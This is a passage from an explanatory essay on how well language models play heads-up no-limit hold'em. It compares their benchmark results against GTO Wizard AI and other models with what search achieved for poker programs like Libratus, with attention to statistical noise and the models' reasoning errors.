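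Brown's slides show that extra computing can stop helping when there is no reliable way to check answers. Generating many answers and choosing the most common one raised the score of Minerva, a Google language model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of mathematics problems, but the gains levelled off before 100 answers. By contrast, the guaranteed limit on CFR's error keeps shrinking as it runs. Training models to reason at length has worked much better than choosing the most common answer. According to the slides, OpenAI's o1 thought for seconds, o3 for minutes, and the model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours.

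No theorem limits how much worse a language model can do by thinking longer. Such a theorem exists for subgame solving, the search method Libratus used, but it didn't cover the program as it actually played. Still, its developers knew which approximations they had made and could compare the program with and without search in the same situations.

Search in poker also depended much less on the quality of its starting point than reasoning in a language model does. Brown told Latent Space that extra thinking would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, just as a pigeon wouldn't get better at chess by thinking for a thousand years. In the two-round poker game, subgame solving cut the exploitability of even the crudest blueprint by a factor of almost six. A solver with exact rules can largely make up for a poor starting strategy, but a language model has to reason with the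 same abilities that produce its first guess.

Brown also points out that a model can't recover a fact it never learned, such as someone's date of birth, by thinking for longer. He adds that self-play loses its guarantee outside two-player zero-sum games, and that the search methods used in poker break down when much more information is hidden. He doesn't expect extensions of those methods to produce a superhuman programmer, and prefers to work on general reasoning.

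One of Latent Space's hosts noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had found tree search of little use for its language models. This is an objection to copying the search methods of game programs, but not to spending more computing on each answer. Brown's slides show that DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer answers as its accuracy rose in training, without any tree of moves. Libratus is a real example of computing during play replacing a huge amount of preparation. How much of it a language model can replace is a question for experiments on language models, and the exchange rate from poker is no guide. (Latent Space's own notes put it at 1,000 to 10,000 times the model size, without giving a source.)

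### Models playing each other

Reasoning models can now play poker, and several groups have organised games between them. In 2025 PokerBattle.ai ran a tournament for nine models, which OpenAI's o3 won. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reported that most models played well but struggled with bluffing, position and basic mathematics.

Each model started with $100,000 and played 3,799 hands, according to a summary posted by SweetSoftPillow, *AI Poker Tournament Results*. o3 won $36,691, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won $33,641 and xAI's Grok won $28,796, while Meta's Llama 4 lost everything. These figures are not corrected for luck. If results varied as much from hand to hand as in the Libratus match, luck alone would typically move a player's average by about 225 mbb/hand, more than Libratus's margin of victory. The order of the top three is therefore very weak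 evidence of which model played best.

*LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026) had six models play each other heads-up in matches of 1,000 hands, 15,000 hands in total. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, winning 1,433 mbb/hand over 5,000 hands, which is too much to be luck. But its opponents would have lost only about half as much by folding every hand, so the result mostly shows how badly they played.

Larger tests have used full tables. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* had 17 models play 20,000 hands at a ten-seat table. *Poker Arena* (2026) ran 50 sessions of 1,000 hands with seven models, and scored nine abilities, such as choosing bet sizes, because total winnings may not show why a model did well. In early 2026 Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* announced a tournament in HUNL itself. Games between language models only rank them against each other, so the winner may still be far weaker than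 a dedicated program.

### Against a superhuman program

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) provides a much better test. The researchers work for GTO Wizard, which sells poker study tools ("GTO" means game theory optimal, the players' term for equilibrium play). The company's program, GTO Wizard AI, learned by self-play and computes its strategy during the hand. In 2022 it beat Slumbot by 194 mbb/hand over 150,000 hands.

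Each language model played 5,000 hands of HUNL against it, with the same blinds and stacks as in the Libratus match. The models received a written history of the hand and had no tools. AIVAT, the method DeepStack's developers used, removed much of the luck from the results. Li and colleagues later tested two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, against the same opponent over at least 5,000 hands, also using AIVAT. They also tested three models with PokerSkill, a set of rules written by experienced players. The table gives results in mbb/hand, with one standard error.

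| Player | Unaided | With PokerSkill's rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| GPT-5.3 | −160 ± 30 | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| GPT-5.4 | −178 ± 37 | |
| Slumbot | −194 ± 41 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 86 | −80 ± 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 ± 45 | |
| Kimi K2.5 | −414 ± 125 | |
| Grok 4 | −600 ± 151 | |
| Always folding | −646 ± 33 | |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 256 | |
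| PokerSkill's rules with no language model | | −132 ± 19 |

(The GPT-5 models used their highest reasoning setting. Li and colleagues give a standard error of 44 for Claude Opus 4.6 unaided, about half the original figure. Always folding costs less than the usual 750, presumably because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folds first.)

Progress has been rapid. GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as a player who always folds, while GPT-5.3, less than three years later, lost about a quarter as much as that player. But the differences among the best models are small compared with the noise. Li and colleagues call it a "paradox" that GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.3, and suggest that deeper reasoning may give a model too many factors to weigh. But the gap is 18 mbb/hand with a standard error of nearly 50, so it may be due to chance.

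The same noise limits what the benchmark can show about Brown's argument. GPT-5.3 took about a minute and a half per hand at the lower of its two reasoning settings and over five minutes at the higher one, and the total cost rose from $288 to $1,041. The higher setting did better by 22 mbb/hand, which is less than half a standard error. The noise could hide a useful gain, and a 3.6-fold increase in cost is small by the standards of Brown's claim. But the results show no sign of the dramatic improvement that search brought to poker programs.

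One reason is that the models still make simple mistakes. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. The error normally appeared before the flop and continued through the rest of the hand.

A more basic problem is that the models consider only the hand they hold. When Anna has a losing hand at equilibrium, bluffing and checking are worth the same, so she can't work out that she should bluff half the time by thinking about that hand alone. She has to consider all the hands she could have. GPT-5.3 doesn't seem to do this. When it faced an opening raise, it re-raised only with its very best hands and called with almost all the rest, so an observant opponent could treat every re-raise as a sign of strength.

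Brown told Latent Space that he used to think AI systems needed explicit models of other players, but now expects sufficiently capable language models to develop this understanding on their own. They may, but the models in this benchmark hadn't learned to track what an opponent could infer about their cards.

The benchmark also barely penalises this weakness, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents. The benchmark penalises actions that lose money against an equilibrium strategy, but not actions that a player takes too often or too rarely. If rock-paper-scissors were scored this way, a model that always played rock would get a perfect score. The losses in the table are therefore a poor measure of how much a clever opponent could win.

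Researchers have also graded single decisions instead of whole hands. PokerBench, which Provost and colleagues discuss, has 11,000 situations with a solver's answers. Li and colleagues report that even models trained on such material fell short of solvers. Provost and colleagues object that PokerBench's situations were handpicked, so they don't cover everything a player would meet.

### Adding rules, solvers and code

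PokerSkill uses ordinary software for the part of the job that language models do worst. The software reads the cards and the betting, identifies which of about 60 betting patterns and 23 types of hand apply, and gives the model advice for that situation only. It also gives each hand a "budget" for betting and calling. With a middling pair, for instance, the model might be able to call one or two bets before it has to fold, and large bets use up the budget faster. The model then chooses among the remaining actions.

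With these rules, GPT-5.5 cut its losses from 132 to 57 mbb/hand. The rules alone, with software that always took the first acceptable action, also lost 132. GPT-5.5 with the rules did better than either alone by more than two standard errors. For the two Claude models, the advantage over the rules alone could easily be luck. Li and colleagues call the system "solver-free", which is true during play, but the experts who wrote the rules had spent years studying solver strategies, so the system still relies on some earlier solver computation.

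Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players*, found that unaided models couldn't compete with traditional algorithms. The models relied on rules of thumb, misunderstood facts and sometimes acted against their own reasoning. The researchers then built ToolPoker, which lets a model get equilibrium actions directly from an outside solver. According to Li and colleagues, ToolPoker plays limit hold'em, not HUNL. Such a system can play well without being able to work out a good strategy in words, because the solver computes it.

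A model could also write its own poker program. Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to do this in *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, then had the programs play six-player tournaments and averaged the results over several trials to reduce the effect of luck. Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, came first. A model that wrote and ran a good CFR solver would have the exact rules and payoffs that its written reasoning lacks. That would be impressive programming, and perhaps the most likely way for a general model to reach Libratus's level, but this tournament didn't include a strong heads-up program for comparison.

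### Has a general model caught up?

None of these tests shows a general language model matching a top dedicated program or top professionals at HUNL. In June 2026, GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* still carried the line "Every major LLM benchmarked. None have won." The newest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, played in April and May. Their developers have since released stronger ones, so the results may well understate what the best models can do now.

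Li and colleagues argue that their system has already overtaken Slumbot because it lost less to GTO Wizard AI. For GPT-5.5 with the rules, the difference is about three standard errors, but losing less to a shared opponent doesn't show that it would beat Slumbot in a match. Slumbot's limited set of bet sizes may give GTO Wizard AI opportunities that a language model wouldn't find. In an undergraduate thesis, Yuanheng Li (2026) tested an agent directly against Slumbot. The agent combined a language model with separate parts for equilibrium play and for exploiting opponents, and it didn't beat Slumbot.

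The comparison with people is even less certain. The four professionals lost 147 mbb/hand to Libratus, and GPT-5.5, without help, lost 132 to GTO Wizard AI. The opponents were different programs, so the similar losses don't mean that the model plays as well as the professionals did. Provost and colleagues write that models are approaching the level of professionals, but their results include no scores for professionals.

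A longer match against a strong program would be fairly cheap. GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill had a standard error of 21 mbb/hand after at least 5,000 hands. Reducing that to 10 would take about 22,000 hands and cost around $6,600 at the 30 cents a hand that Li and colleagues paid. Professionals could play the same program under the same conditions to provide the missing human score.

To match what Libratus did, a model would also have to face specialists who could study its play every night and try to exploit its weaknesses the next day. Testing it with local best response, the simple adversary that exposed earlier programs, would help too, but this requires knowing how the model would play every hand it might hold. On the flop, there are 1,081 possible pairs of cards. If each answer cost ten cents, asking about every pair once would cost $108 for a single decision, and the tester would have to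 ask many times to learn how often the model bluffs.
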